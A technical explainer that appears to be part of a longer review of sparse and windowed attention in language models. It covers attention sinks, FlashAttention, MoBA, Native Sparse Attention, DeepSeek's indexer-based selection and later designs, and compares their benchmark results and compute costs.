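Global tokens, which attend to the whole text, do not suit a model that predicts the next token, because they could pass information about later tokens back to earlier positions, including the token to be predicted. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, notes this problem for ETC, the model BigBird builds on. For next-token prediction, Beltagy and colleagues used only windowed attention, with gaps between the attended tokens in a few heads.

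### How far information travels through stacked windows

With windows alone, information can still move beyond w tokens, because each token attends to neighbours that have already attended to their own neighbours in the previous layer. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives the maximum distance as L(w − 1) tokens for L layers. If all 36 layers of the larger gpt-oss model had windows of 128 tokens, the last layer could draw on at most 4,572 earlier tokens, about 3 percent of the model's context.

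The distance over which information remains useful is probably much shorter. At each layer, a token's contribution is averaged, with weights, with everything else in the window. The layer then adds the result to the vector it received, through a residual connection, so the vector continues to describe largely the token at that position. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that the influence of distant tokens therefore shrinks exponentially, and that the effective reach is proportional to w regardless of the number of layers. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes a reach that grows with depth, but less than proportionally. A trained model might learn to relay some kinds of information better than an averaging argument predicts, and *Thinking Outside the Box* treats the amount that survives as an empirical question.

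### Attention sinks

Windows can also fail because they drop the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens carry no useful information. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) took models trained with dense attention and kept only the most recent tokens in the cache. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when the cache held the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

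Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one. Even when no token is relevant, a head must still assign all of its weight, and models learn to put it on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. They call these tokens attention sinks. Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and a thousand others have a score of 0. The first token gets 75 percent of the weight, and the others share the remaining 25 percent. Once the first token leaves the window, the others share all of the weight, and each counts four times as much as it did during training.

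The damage varied between models. For Pythia-12B, dropping the first tokens raised perplexity only from 12.1 to 21.6. Keeping four sinks let several models run stably over 4 million tokens, but they could still use only the text in the window.

Models trained with windows can avoid the problem from the start. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number b for each head, which enters the denominator of softmax:

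$$w_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here the x are the scores and the w are the weights. The weights can now add up to less than one, so a head can give little or no weight to every token.

### Mixing windows with dense layers

Most recent models that use windowed attention also keep some dense layers. The gpt-oss models alternate dense layers with layers that have 128-token windows. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has five layers with 1,024-token windows for each dense layer. Olmo 3 uses 4,096-token windows in three of every four layers and always makes the last layer dense. A windowed layer cannot attend directly to text outside its window, but it can use information from that text that earlier dense layers have added to its input vectors.

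These models avoid a large part of the computation, but their dense layers still make the number of comparisons grow with the square of the context length. In a model of GPT-3's width, Gemma 3's arrangement would cut total computation by 39 percent at 131,072 tokens and by 73 percent at about a million.

The effect on the cache can be larger. Gemma 4 31B has 50 windowed layers and 10 dense ones, and *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) lists their dimensions. At two bytes per number and 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 10.7 gigabytes for the dense layers and 0.8 for the windowed layers. Without windows, those 50 layers would take 107 gigabytes. The dense layers take 10.7 gigabytes rather than 107 partly because they have 4 key-value heads instead of 16.

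Using fewer key-value heads can save more attention time than using windows. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* simulated a scaled-up version of gpt-oss. Removing the model's windows doubled the part of attention time that grows with context, while increasing its key-value heads from 16 to 128 multiplied that time by eight.

Developers disagree somewhat on how much the windows reduce quality. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found a minimal effect on perplexity even with seven windowed layers for each dense one. *InfiX-V1* (2026) found that simply replacing three of every four dense layers with windowed ones made its model worse, and largely solved this by giving the windowed layers more key-value heads. Perplexity is also a weak test of long-range reading, because a model could lose much of its access to distant text with little change in its average loss. When Child and colleagues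 raised the minimum context in their Enwik8 evaluation from 6,144 to 12,160 bytes, the loss fell only from 0.995 to 0.991 bits per byte.

### Why fewer comparisons did not always save time

Early sparse methods often ran no faster than dense attention, even when they did much less arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to data movement. A graphics chip has a large main memory and a very small, much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. Standard attention spent most of its time moving data to and from main memory. It wrote the scores for all pairs of tokens there, read them back for softmax, wrote out the weights, and read those back to combine the values.

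FlashAttention computes the same dense attention without writing out the full table of scores. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into fast memory, finishes all the steps for that block, and moves on to the next. Because each softmax weight depends on the total over all tokens, FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects it as needed.

For example, one block might contain the scores 1 and 0, and the next block the score 2. To avoid very large numbers, the program subtracts the highest score so far from each score, then raises *e* to the power of the result. After the first block, the highest score is 1 and the total is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368. The second block raises the highest score to 2, so the program multiplies the old total by $e^{1-2}$, or 0.368, which gives 0.503, and adds 1 for the new score. The new total, 1.503, is the same as if the program had processed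 all three scores at once. The program corrects the partial sum of the values in the same way.

During training, FlashAttention also recomputes scores that standard attention would have stored. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
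| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the computation still grows with the square of the length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. FlashAttention also doesn't shrink the KV cache.

This made dense attention much more competitive. On a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast as standard attention, compared with 1.7 times for local windows and 1.3 times for Reformer, which groups similar tokens and compares them only within groups. Some approximate methods were faster than FlashAttention on longer texts.

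Scattered patterns also use chips inefficiently, because chips load neighbouring numbers together and multiply whole blocks of them at once. If a query needs 100 tokens scattered across a text and the chip works in blocks of 64, the chip may have to load 6,400 tokens. Beltagy and colleagues found that a simple program for windows with gaps was too slow to use, so they wrote special code for the chip. Zaheer and colleagues applied BigBird's pattern to blocks of tokens instead of single tokens, and kept the number of random blocks small because collecting them was inefficient. Dao and colleagues built a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks, and its running time fell in proportion to the number skipped.

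A fixed pattern suits such hardware because the developer knows in advance which blocks the chip will read. But the pattern doesn't change with the text. When Child and colleagues examined a dense 128-layer model trained on images, they found that most layers put their attention weight on few positions, which encouraged them to try sparse attention. In some of those layers, the positions depended on the image, so no fixed pattern could reproduce them.

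## Sparse attention that learns which tokens to read

Selecting by content means choosing, separately for each token, which earlier tokens it will attend to. Developers want to avoid computing every attention score, so they need a way to estimate relevance with less computation, either for whole blocks of text or for single tokens. They also need a way to make the estimate accurate, which is difficult because picking the highest-scoring items is an all-or-nothing step, so backpropagation provides no direct signal that the model should have picked something else.

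### Choosing blocks by their average key

*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Mixture of Block Attention, which Moonshot AI developed for its assistant, Kimi. The method divides the context into equal blocks and averages the keys in each one. A query computes its dot product with every average and attends to all the tokens in the blocks with the highest results. It also always attends to the earlier tokens in its own block. The method adds no parameters, so a developer can switch a layer between dense attention and MoBA partway through training.

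Ranking blocks by their average key can hide a relevant token. If one key in a block of 512 would score 8 and all the others 0, the average scores 8/512, or about 0.016, and the block ranks below one in which every key scores 0.1. In a block of 64 tokens, the same key would raise the average to 0.125, enough to rank higher. Lu and colleagues tested block size on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens, always selecting a quarter of the blocks. The loss was about 0.01 higher with 8 large blocks than with finer divisions. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) also concluded that smaller blocks work better, based on a statistical model of the selection step. Small blocks run slowly on graphics chips, so the team wrote a faster program to process them. Their improved MoBA models matched dense ones.

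Lu and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models with 568 million to 2.1 billion parameters. On texts of 8,000 tokens, where each token attended to at most 1,536 others, MoBA's loss stayed within about 0.001 of dense attention's at every size. On the last tokens of texts four times as long, which have the most earlier text to search, MoBA did slightly worse in all five comparisons, though the gap narrowed as compute grew. If the fitted exponents hold (0.108 for MoBA and 0.097 for dense attention), the gap would eventually close, but five small models are weak evidence for that.

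Moonshot extended Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to a context of a million tokens, using MoBA in 29 layers and dense attention in the last three. At 128,000 tokens, this model scored 78.2 percent on RULER, a set of long-context tests, and a fully dense version scored 78.5. With MoBA, attention ran up to 6.5 times as fast on a prompt of a million tokens. But the model used MoBA only to process the prompt and generated its answers with dense attention, so these tests provide little evidence about sparse decoding.

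### Native Sparse Attention

*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents the Chinese developer DeepSeek's design for using sparse attention in training, prefilling and decoding. Each query attends to the earlier text through three branches.

- In the compressed branch, a small learned network turns 32 neighbouring tokens into one key and one value, and a new group starts every 16 tokens. The query attends to all of these summaries.
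- The selected branch uses the attention weights from the compressed branch to rank blocks of 64 tokens. The query attends to every token in 16 blocks, which always include the first block of the text and the two most recent ones.
- The sliding branch covers the last 512 tokens.

The layer multiplies each branch's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, then adds the results. Each branch has its own keys and values because Yuan and colleagues were concerned that if the branches shared them, the model would learn local patterns at the expense of the other branches, since nearby text is the easiest to learn from.

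At 65,536 tokens, a query reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. That total of 5,632 entries is 11.6 times fewer than dense attention reads. At a million tokens, it would read about 65,536 summaries, and the selected and recent tokens would add only 1,536 entries. The work per token still grows in proportion to the context, but at a sixteenth of the rate of dense attention.

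Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with sparse attention and one with dense attention, on 270 billion tokens. Each had 27 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. The sparse model had a lower loss throughout training. It averaged 45.6 percent on nine general tests, compared with 44.3 for the dense model, and 46.9 percent on selected long-context tasks from LongBench, compared with 43.7. At 65,536 tokens, sparse attention ran nine times as fast as dense attention in the forward pass and six times as fast in the backward pass, which computes the changes to the parameters.

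They also applied sparse selection to the dense model after training, computing all the attention scores for each query and keeping only the highest. This gave the best possible choice of tokens, but the model scored 42.3 percent on the LongBench tasks, lower than with dense attention. A model trained only with dense attention apparently depends on some of the many small weights that selection removes, and training with sparsity can let a model adapt to losing them. The comparison does not show how much of the sparse model's lead came from selection, because that model also had the compressed and sliding branches.

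### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects single tokens

Ten months later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a simpler method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects single tokens. It adds an indexer, a small component that scores all the earlier tokens, and computes full attention only for the best-scoring ones. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, the index score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j} \cdot \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

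For each of its H heads, the indexer computes a query $q_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$ from the current token. It also computes one key $k_s$ from each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a poor match in one head cannot cancel a good match in another. DeepSeek chose ReLU for speed. The indexer needs no softmax to make its selection, has few heads, and can run with 8-bit numbers.

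In an invented example, there are six earlier tokens and two indexer heads, and the model keeps k = 2 of the tokens. The first head has the query (1, 2) and the weight 1, and the second has the query (2, −1) and the weight 0.5.

| Earlier token | Indexer key | Product, head 1 | Product, head 2 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 | −2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0.0 |
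| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −4 | 3.0 |

Token 4 scores 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. Token 2 scores 4, because ReLU turns the −2 into zero. The model selects these two tokens and skips the other four.

The layer then computes ordinary attention over the selected tokens, using its main queries, keys and values. It does not use the index scores again. Suppose the main attention scores of the six tokens are 0, 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1. Dense attention would give token 4 a weight of 0.62 and token 2 a weight of 0.23. With only these two selected, softmax raises the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The dropped tokens together had 16 percent of the dense weight.

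DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens, or one in 64 at its full context of 131,072. Yuan and colleagues had argued against selecting individual tokens because scattered memory reads are slow. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids some of this inefficiency by storing one compressed vector per token in each layer and sharing it across all the query heads. All the heads then use the same selection, and the chip can use each vector it loads many times.

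### Training the indexer to imitate dense attention

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with dense attention, and continued its pretraining in two stages. In the first, the dense warm-up, the model kept using dense attention and DeepSeek trained only the indexer. For each token, it added up the main attention weights across all heads and divided by their total. This gave a target distribution *p*, which shows how dense attention had spread its weight over the earlier text. Softmax turned the index scores into a second distribution, *q*. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

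$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as *q* gives too little probability to tokens that have a high weight in *p*. The six-token example, with a single main attention head, gives these values:

| Earlier token | Dense weight *p* | Indexer's estimate *q* | Weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0 |
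| 2 | 0.227 | 0.164 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0 |

The divergence is about 0.04. Training would lower the index score of token 4 relative to the others, although the selection is already right because it depends only on the ranking of the scores.

The warm-up took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences with 131,072 tokens each, or 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. In this stage, the main model learned only from the next-token prediction loss, and the indexer only from the KL divergence, now computed over just the selected tokens. The KL loss could no longer directly detect a token that the indexer had wrongly left out, so the warm-up matters a good deal.

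Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar approach that selected blocks of tokens. In a model with 3 billion parameters, a selector trained with KL divergence led to a higher loss than their own method. DeepSeek-V3.2 selected single tokens, was far larger, and started from a trained dense model. The two papers do not show which of these differences made the approach work.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the experimental sparse version of the model performed about as well as the dense V3.1-Terminus on short and long tasks. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, and users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers, rated the two models similarly. Both had the same training after pretraining, but the sparse model had also seen nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have made up for some loss from sparsity. A fairer comparison would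 have given the dense model the same extra training.

### The part that stays quadratic

The indexer still scores every earlier token for every new one. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention makes about 0.27 billion comparisons per layer and the indexer makes 8.6 billion. In a text eight times as long, the main attention makes eight times as many, about 2.1 billion, and the indexer makes 64 times as many, about 550 billion. Each index comparison takes much less compute than a main one, which is why the method saved so much time at 128,000 tokens, but at a million tokens the indexer accounts for a major part of the compute.

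DeepSeek Sparse Attention doesn't shrink the KV cache either. A later token might select any earlier one, so the model has to keep all the stored vectors, plus the indexer's keys. On short prompts, there are few tokens to skip, and DeepSeek runs a masked form of ordinary attention because it is faster.

### Compressing the history in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with million-token contexts: Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, and Flash, with 13 billion. Both shorten the history before searching it, using two methods that mostly alternate from layer to layer.

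In compressed sparse attention, the layer merges every four tokens into one entry. Each entry is a learned weighted sum of its own four tokens and the four before them. The layer makes compressed indexer keys in the same way. The indexer scores all the entries with the V3.2 formula, and the query attends to the 512 highest-scoring entries in Flash or 1,024 in Pro. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the query attends to all the entries. A million tokens become about 8,000 entries, few enough for the query to attend to without selection.

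Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form. This lets them read recent tokens that are not yet part of a finished entry, and nearby text usually matters most for predicting the next token. As in gpt-oss, a head's attention weights can add up to less than one.

Flash has 43 layers. The first two use only the sliding window, 21 have an indexer, and 20 read the heavily compressed history, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Because only 21 layers have an indexer, and each indexer scores one entry for every four tokens, the indexers make about an eighth as many comparisons as they would if every layer scored every token. At 1,048,576 tokens, each indexer still scores 262,144 entries for every new token. With the dimensions DeepSeek gives, this takes about 50 times as many multiplications as attending to the 512 selected entries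 and the window, though the indexer uses 4-bit numbers, which take less compute to multiply.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, while Flash needs 10 and 7 percent. Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so its reductions don't come from being a smaller model, but part of them comes from storing and computing with fewer bits. A drawback, Raschka points out, is that the model keeps older text only in compressed form. The indexer can find the right group of four tokens, but it cannot recover a detail lost in merging them.

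DeepSeek again began with dense attention, using it to train Flash on the first trillion of 32 trillion tokens. It introduced sparsity when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length, and gave the indexer a short warm-up. Pro had a longer dense stage. The Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most tests with about a third of the active parameters. DeepSeek had also changed the data, the optimiser and other parts of the network, so that result does not isolate the effect of the new attention.

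Savings per token can also disappear if a model writes more. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* tested a method that has the model declare which parts of the context it needs, so that the indexer can skip the rest. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cut the number of positions scanned per step to 46 percent, but the model took 2.78 times as many steps. Multiplied, these figures imply that total scanning rose by more than a quarter.

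### Sharing entries and selections between layers

In V4, every layer with an indexer stores its own entries and makes its own selection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that shares both between layers and gives each layer that reads the long history one of three modes. A Full layer computes its own entries and indexer keys and makes its own selection. A Reindex layer uses the entries and indexer keys of an earlier layer but selects again with its own query. A Reuse layer reuses both the entries and the selection. Every layer still computes its own main query and its own window of the last 128 tokens.

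The model has 40 layers. The first two use only the window, and the others follow this plan:

| Layers | Tokens per entry | Full | Reindex | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half (18 layers) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Upper half (20 layers) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 |

Only the four Full layers store long-range entries. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, so the whole model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 four-bit numbers (256 bytes) plus 32 bytes of scale factors. Its indexer key adds 128 four-bit numbers (64 bytes) plus 4 bytes of scale factors. The total is 356 bytes per entry, or 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports. A million tokens take about 0.9 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs roughly four times as much memory, and GPT-3's design, at 4.7 megabytes per token, needs more than 5,000 times as much.

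The upper half computes its long-range entries from the output of the lower half. When the model processes a prompt, it can therefore skip the upper half for all but the last 128 tokens, which saves nearly half of the computation. The shortcut is approximate because the upper layers' windows depend on one another, so an exact result would require 20 × 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that using only 128 had a negligible effect on the answers. This fits the argument that stacked windows carry information much less far than they could in theory, although these layers can also read distant text directly.

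The search also takes less computation. For each new token, the first layer of the upper half scores all the earlier entries. Besides selecting 512 entries for its own use, it picks up to 2,048 blocks of eight entries, ranked by the highest score in each block. The four Reindex layers search only these candidates, at most 16,384 entries. DeepSeek calls this a hierarchical indexer. At 1,048,576 tokens, it reduces the number of scores per new token across the whole model from about 6.8 million to 2.7 million. DeepSeek-V4-Flash computes about 5.5 million, with twice as many indexer heads. The four Full layers still search the whole history, so the number of scores per token keeps growing with the context. However, DeepSeek calculates that going from 4,000 to a million tokens adds only a quarter to the computation per generated token.

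Neighbouring layers tend to need similar tokens, so they can share a selection, but sharing it across too many layers hurts accuracy. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2. When one layer in eight made its own selection, scores on three long-context benchmarks fell by less than a point, within the margin of error. When only one in 32 did, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 after extra training to imitate the original model. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 8 of the 38 layers with long-range attention make their own selection, about one in five.

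DeepSeek trained this model with sparse attention from the first token, on texts of 64,000 tokens. Its base model has a quarter as many active parameters as the V4-Pro base model but performed about as well, after training on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. DeepSeek credits better data for part of this, so the effect of attention on quality is again hard to separate. The result still shows that a strong model can learn to select tokens without ever having used dense attention.

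### Searching groups of similar keys

*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026), from Meituan's LongCat team, keeps the index score of DeepSeek Sparse Attention but changes how the model searches. The method divides the text into stretches of 1,024 tokens and sorts the indexer keys in each stretch into groups of eight that point in similar directions. It averages the keys in each group and packs eight groups into a page.

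The model first scores the averages against the query. Each page takes the highest score among its eight averages, so irrelevant groups don't lower the score of a page that contains a relevant one. The model then scores the individual keys in the highest-scoring pages, together with those of the first 64 tokens, the last 512, and any tokens not yet sorted. It selects the final tokens, for example 2,048, from all of these.

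This approach groups keys that point in similar directions, so that their average represents them well. It addresses a weakness of MoBA, which averages the keys of neighbouring tokens even though they may have little in common. Yuan and colleagues considered grouping similar keys for Native Sparse Attention but rejected it because the groups would have unequal sizes, take time to compute, and need regular rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues make all groups the same size, never rebuild the groups in finished stretches, and sort each new stretch while the chip is working on later layers.

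At 1,024K tokens (1,048,576), selection was 4.70 times as fast as in DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Selection and attention together ran 35.6 times as fast as dense attention, compared with 12.7 times for DeepSeek's method. Because selection is only part of the work, the whole model ran only 1.87 to 1.98 times as fast as with DeepSeek's method at this length, and about 1.13 times as fast at 64K. There is one average for every eight tokens, so the work of this search also grows with the square of the text's length.

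The quality tests used two small models on ten tasks, most of which have texts far shorter than a million tokens:

| Average score | Dense attention | DeepSeek Sparse Attention | LongCat Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.19 | 45.11 | 45.04 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 41.96 | 41.93 | 41.85 |

The differences are tiny. But the large speedups and the quality scores were measured at different context lengths, so the tests don't show how well the faster search finds the right tokens in a very long text.

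### Which models use selection

DeepSeek has used learned selection in each of its main models since V3.2. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention for GLM-5. Moonshot was already using MoBA for long requests to Kimi when it published the method. Other companies can run both DeepSeek-V4 models with vLLM, a widely used open program for serving language models.

Much less is known about the leading closed models. The blogger boringbot notes in *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive* that Anthropic and OpenAI publish no comparable description of their architectures. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use fixed windows, but its closed models may be built differently. A long context or a low price is not good evidence of learned selection either, because windows, a smaller cache or more hardware could also make them possible.

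## Whether sparse attention keeps quality as models and contexts grow

DeepSeek's sparse models perform well, but each also differed from its dense predecessor in data, optimiser or amount of training. To isolate sparsity's effect on quality, researchers have to change only the attention. They have now made such comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters trained from scratch, and on models of up to 72 billion that were already trained.

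### Dividing the text among heads

A learned selector can miss a relevant token. *CoWindow Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a fixed pattern in which the heads of a layer together read the whole text. Each key-value head reads the first token, the latest 1,023 tokens, and its own share of everything in between. With eight such heads and a text of 32,768 tokens, each share has 3,968 tokens, so each head reads 4,992 in total. The layer needs no indexer, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length, and eight heads can reduce it at most eightfold. Each head also reads only its own share of the distant text, so a head that has learned to match names, for example, cannot match those in the other shares.

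Shi and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with separate versions of each size using dense attention, CoWindow, MoBA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Each model was first trained on about 20 tokens per parameter in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on about an eighth as many tokens in texts of 32,768. CoWindow's perplexity stayed close to that of dense attention at every size. At 14 billion parameters, their perplexities were equal after the first stage and differed by less than 0.01 after the second.

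CoWindow reduced the total training compute of the 14-billion-parameter model by 3.1 percent in the first stage and 28.5 percent in the second. These savings almost exactly match those calculated from the ratio n/12d in the compute formula for a model of this width. Since the first stage used eight times as many tokens as the second, CoWindow saved only about 7 percent of compute over the whole training run.

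The 14-billion-parameter models scored as follows, in percent. The reasoning average includes the mathematics test, and RULER includes the word-counting test, which asks for the ten most frequent words in a list.

| Attention | Knowledge | Reasoning | Competition mathematics | RULER, 32K tokens | Word counting, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 72.3 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 75.7 |
| CoWindow | 72.7 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
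| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 70.2 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 87.7 | 69.3 |
| MoBA | 70.6 | 59.7 | 39.0 | 87.2 | 67.4 |

The gaps were wider in a test of recall. Shi and colleagues trained small models to memorise 256 random pairs from the start of a sequence and give the second item of a pair when shown the first. In sequences of 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 90.0 percent with dense attention and 89.7 percent with CoWindow. It was 53.7 percent with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, 50.1 percent with MoBA and 25.2 percent with Native Sparse Attention, although all the sparse methods could attend to the same number of tokens per query.

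Shi and colleagues tested their own method against its rivals, with one training run per model, and some of their choices favoured it. In the large models, they gave the sparse methods roughly equal compute for the selected tokens. Reading a token takes about four times as much compute in DeepSeek's design, so that method could read only 1,248 tokens per query in the second stage, compared with CoWindow's 4,992. DeepSeek's own V3.2 model reads 2,048. Unequal token budgets do not explain the results of the recall test, where the budgets were equal. But a working selector should be able to find one matching pair when it can read 1,920 of 8,192 tokens, so the rivals may have failed to learn good selection in such small models. DeepSeek had trained its first indexer to imitate a dense model that was already trained.

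Another experiment provides better evidence for the pattern itself, because it changed only how the heads divided the distant text. When all eight heads read the same distant window, recall was 21.3 percent. It rose to 32.9 percent with two different windows, 52.3 percent with four, and 89.7 percent with eight, which together covered the whole text.

### Adding sparsity to finished models

Developers can also make attention sparse in a trained dense model without retraining it. Nawrot and colleagues tested six such methods, three for prefilling and three for decoding, on nine tasks with inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The methods skipped up to 95 percent of the comparisons. The 2025 version of the study covered Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and a January 2026 revision extended it to three model families.

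One study compared small dense models with large sparse ones that used the same amount of compute. At 32,000 tokens, a model with 14 billion parameters took more compute than a dense one with 7 billion, however sparse its attention was, because most of the compute was spent on the parameters rather than on attention. At 128,000 tokens, attention took so much of the compute that a large sparse model could run on the same amount as a small dense one, and the large sparse models scored higher. The best choice when processing the prompt was to make between a fifteenth and a fifth of the comparisons between tokens that dense attention makes. When generating text, making even a twentieth of them was worthwhile.

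Sparse decoding lowered scores more for small models than for large ones. Quest, a sparse decoding method, divides the KV cache into pages and loads only those that look most relevant to each new token. At 128,000 tokens, loading a twentieth of the cache cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.29 to 0.06, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models lost less than 0.05. But in prefilling, models of all sizes lost between 0.10 and 0.15 at high sparsity.

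Nawrot and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from model size, input length and compression, which is the factor by which sparsity reduces the number of comparisons. Under this formula, each doubling of compression requires about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many parameters to maintain accuracy in decoding, and 1.4 to 1.7 times as many in prefilling. The formula applies the same compression penalty to models of every size, so it does not capture the small model's greater losses. It also predicted some tasks poorly, especially one that requires following events through a story.

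The revised study concludes that longer inputs tolerate more sparsity. One likely reason is that keeping the same percentage of a longer input leaves more tokens. For example, 5% of 16,384 tokens is 819, while 5% of 131,072 is 6,554. But in the study's first version, the smallest model with Quest tolerated twelvefold compression at 16,000 tokens and only fivefold at 128,000, so the rule may not hold for small models.

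### Tasks that need more of the text

Averages over the nine tasks hid losses on individual tasks. In the first version of the study, nearly every combination of model, method and input length had at least one task on which accuracy fell significantly before compression reached fivefold. The only exception was the 72-billion-parameter model with Quest, which showed no significant fall on any task at tenfold compression. The safe limits on compression may be lower still, because each test used only 100 examples. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, that is too few for a fall from 50 to 40 percent to count as significant.

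Accuracy held up best on questions about a single passage, whose answers depend on a few tokens. Even at twentyfold compression, the models answered these questions as well as they did with dense attention. When a prompt contained sixteen questions about different chapters of a story, every method except Quest lost accuracy. Methods that choose one set of tokens for many queries must divide a limited token budget among all the questions.

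Tasks that involve the whole text were harder. In word counting, any skipped passage may contain words that should be counted. Another task was to find which variables had a given value after a chain of assignments, where one variable might be copied from a second, which was copied from a third. Most methods lost accuracy on this task at only threefold compression, probably because the relevance of an early assignment becomes clear only after the later ones have been followed. No method was best on every task. Prefilling by blocks did better on the assignment task but was poor at answering many separate questions.

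Quest did well on the sixteen questions about a story but lost accuracy steadily when it had to retrieve four values from a list of random symbols. Nawrot and colleagues attribute this to the keys of random symbols, which are distributed differently from those of ordinary language and are harder to tell apart.

Quality also depends on whether the model can return to skipped text. Some methods save memory by permanently deleting tokens that seem unimportant once the model has processed the prompt. If the model later changes its approach, it may need the deleted tokens. Quest avoids this problem by keeping the entire cache and selecting from it again at each step, but this saves no memory.

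### Training sparse and finishing dense

In *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention*, Peng, Ghosh and Quesnelle (2026) used sparse attention only during the first part of training. Each layer averages neighbouring queries, keys and values into summaries at several levels of detail. It keeps all the coarsest summaries and adds the highest-ranked finer entries, using either vector length or a form of attention that takes less compute to rank them. It then runs ordinary dense attention on this shorter sequence and copies the results back to the original positions.

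In the main experiment, the shortened sequence was at most half as long as the original, so it required at most a quarter of the comparisons. The method needs many queries at once, so it cannot generate text, which provides only one new query at a time. Peng and colleagues therefore switched to dense attention for the last part of training.

They tested this on a model with 530 million parameters and a context of 98,304 single-byte tokens. All runs used the same data and lasted 16,000 training steps.

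| Sparse steps | Dense steps | GPU-hours | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 303.2 | 0.7237 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 214.7 | 0.7102 |
| 11,000 | 5,000 | 219.6 | 0.7001 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 228.0 | 0.6980 |

The loss jumped to between 1.12 and 1.57 when the model switched to dense attention, because most of its layers had never used it. The loss recovered within about 1,500 steps and then fell below that of the dense model. The combined sparse and dense training took 25 to 29 percent less GPU time.

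The saving in time is more convincing than the gain in quality. Peng and colleagues report two final losses for the setting in the last row, 0.6980 and 0.6831, and the difference between them is more than half the apparent improvement over dense attention. The losses also come from the training text, not from held-out text. Peng and colleagues suggest that selection may keep a model from overfitting its limited training data, and leave open whether the benefit would last through much longer training.

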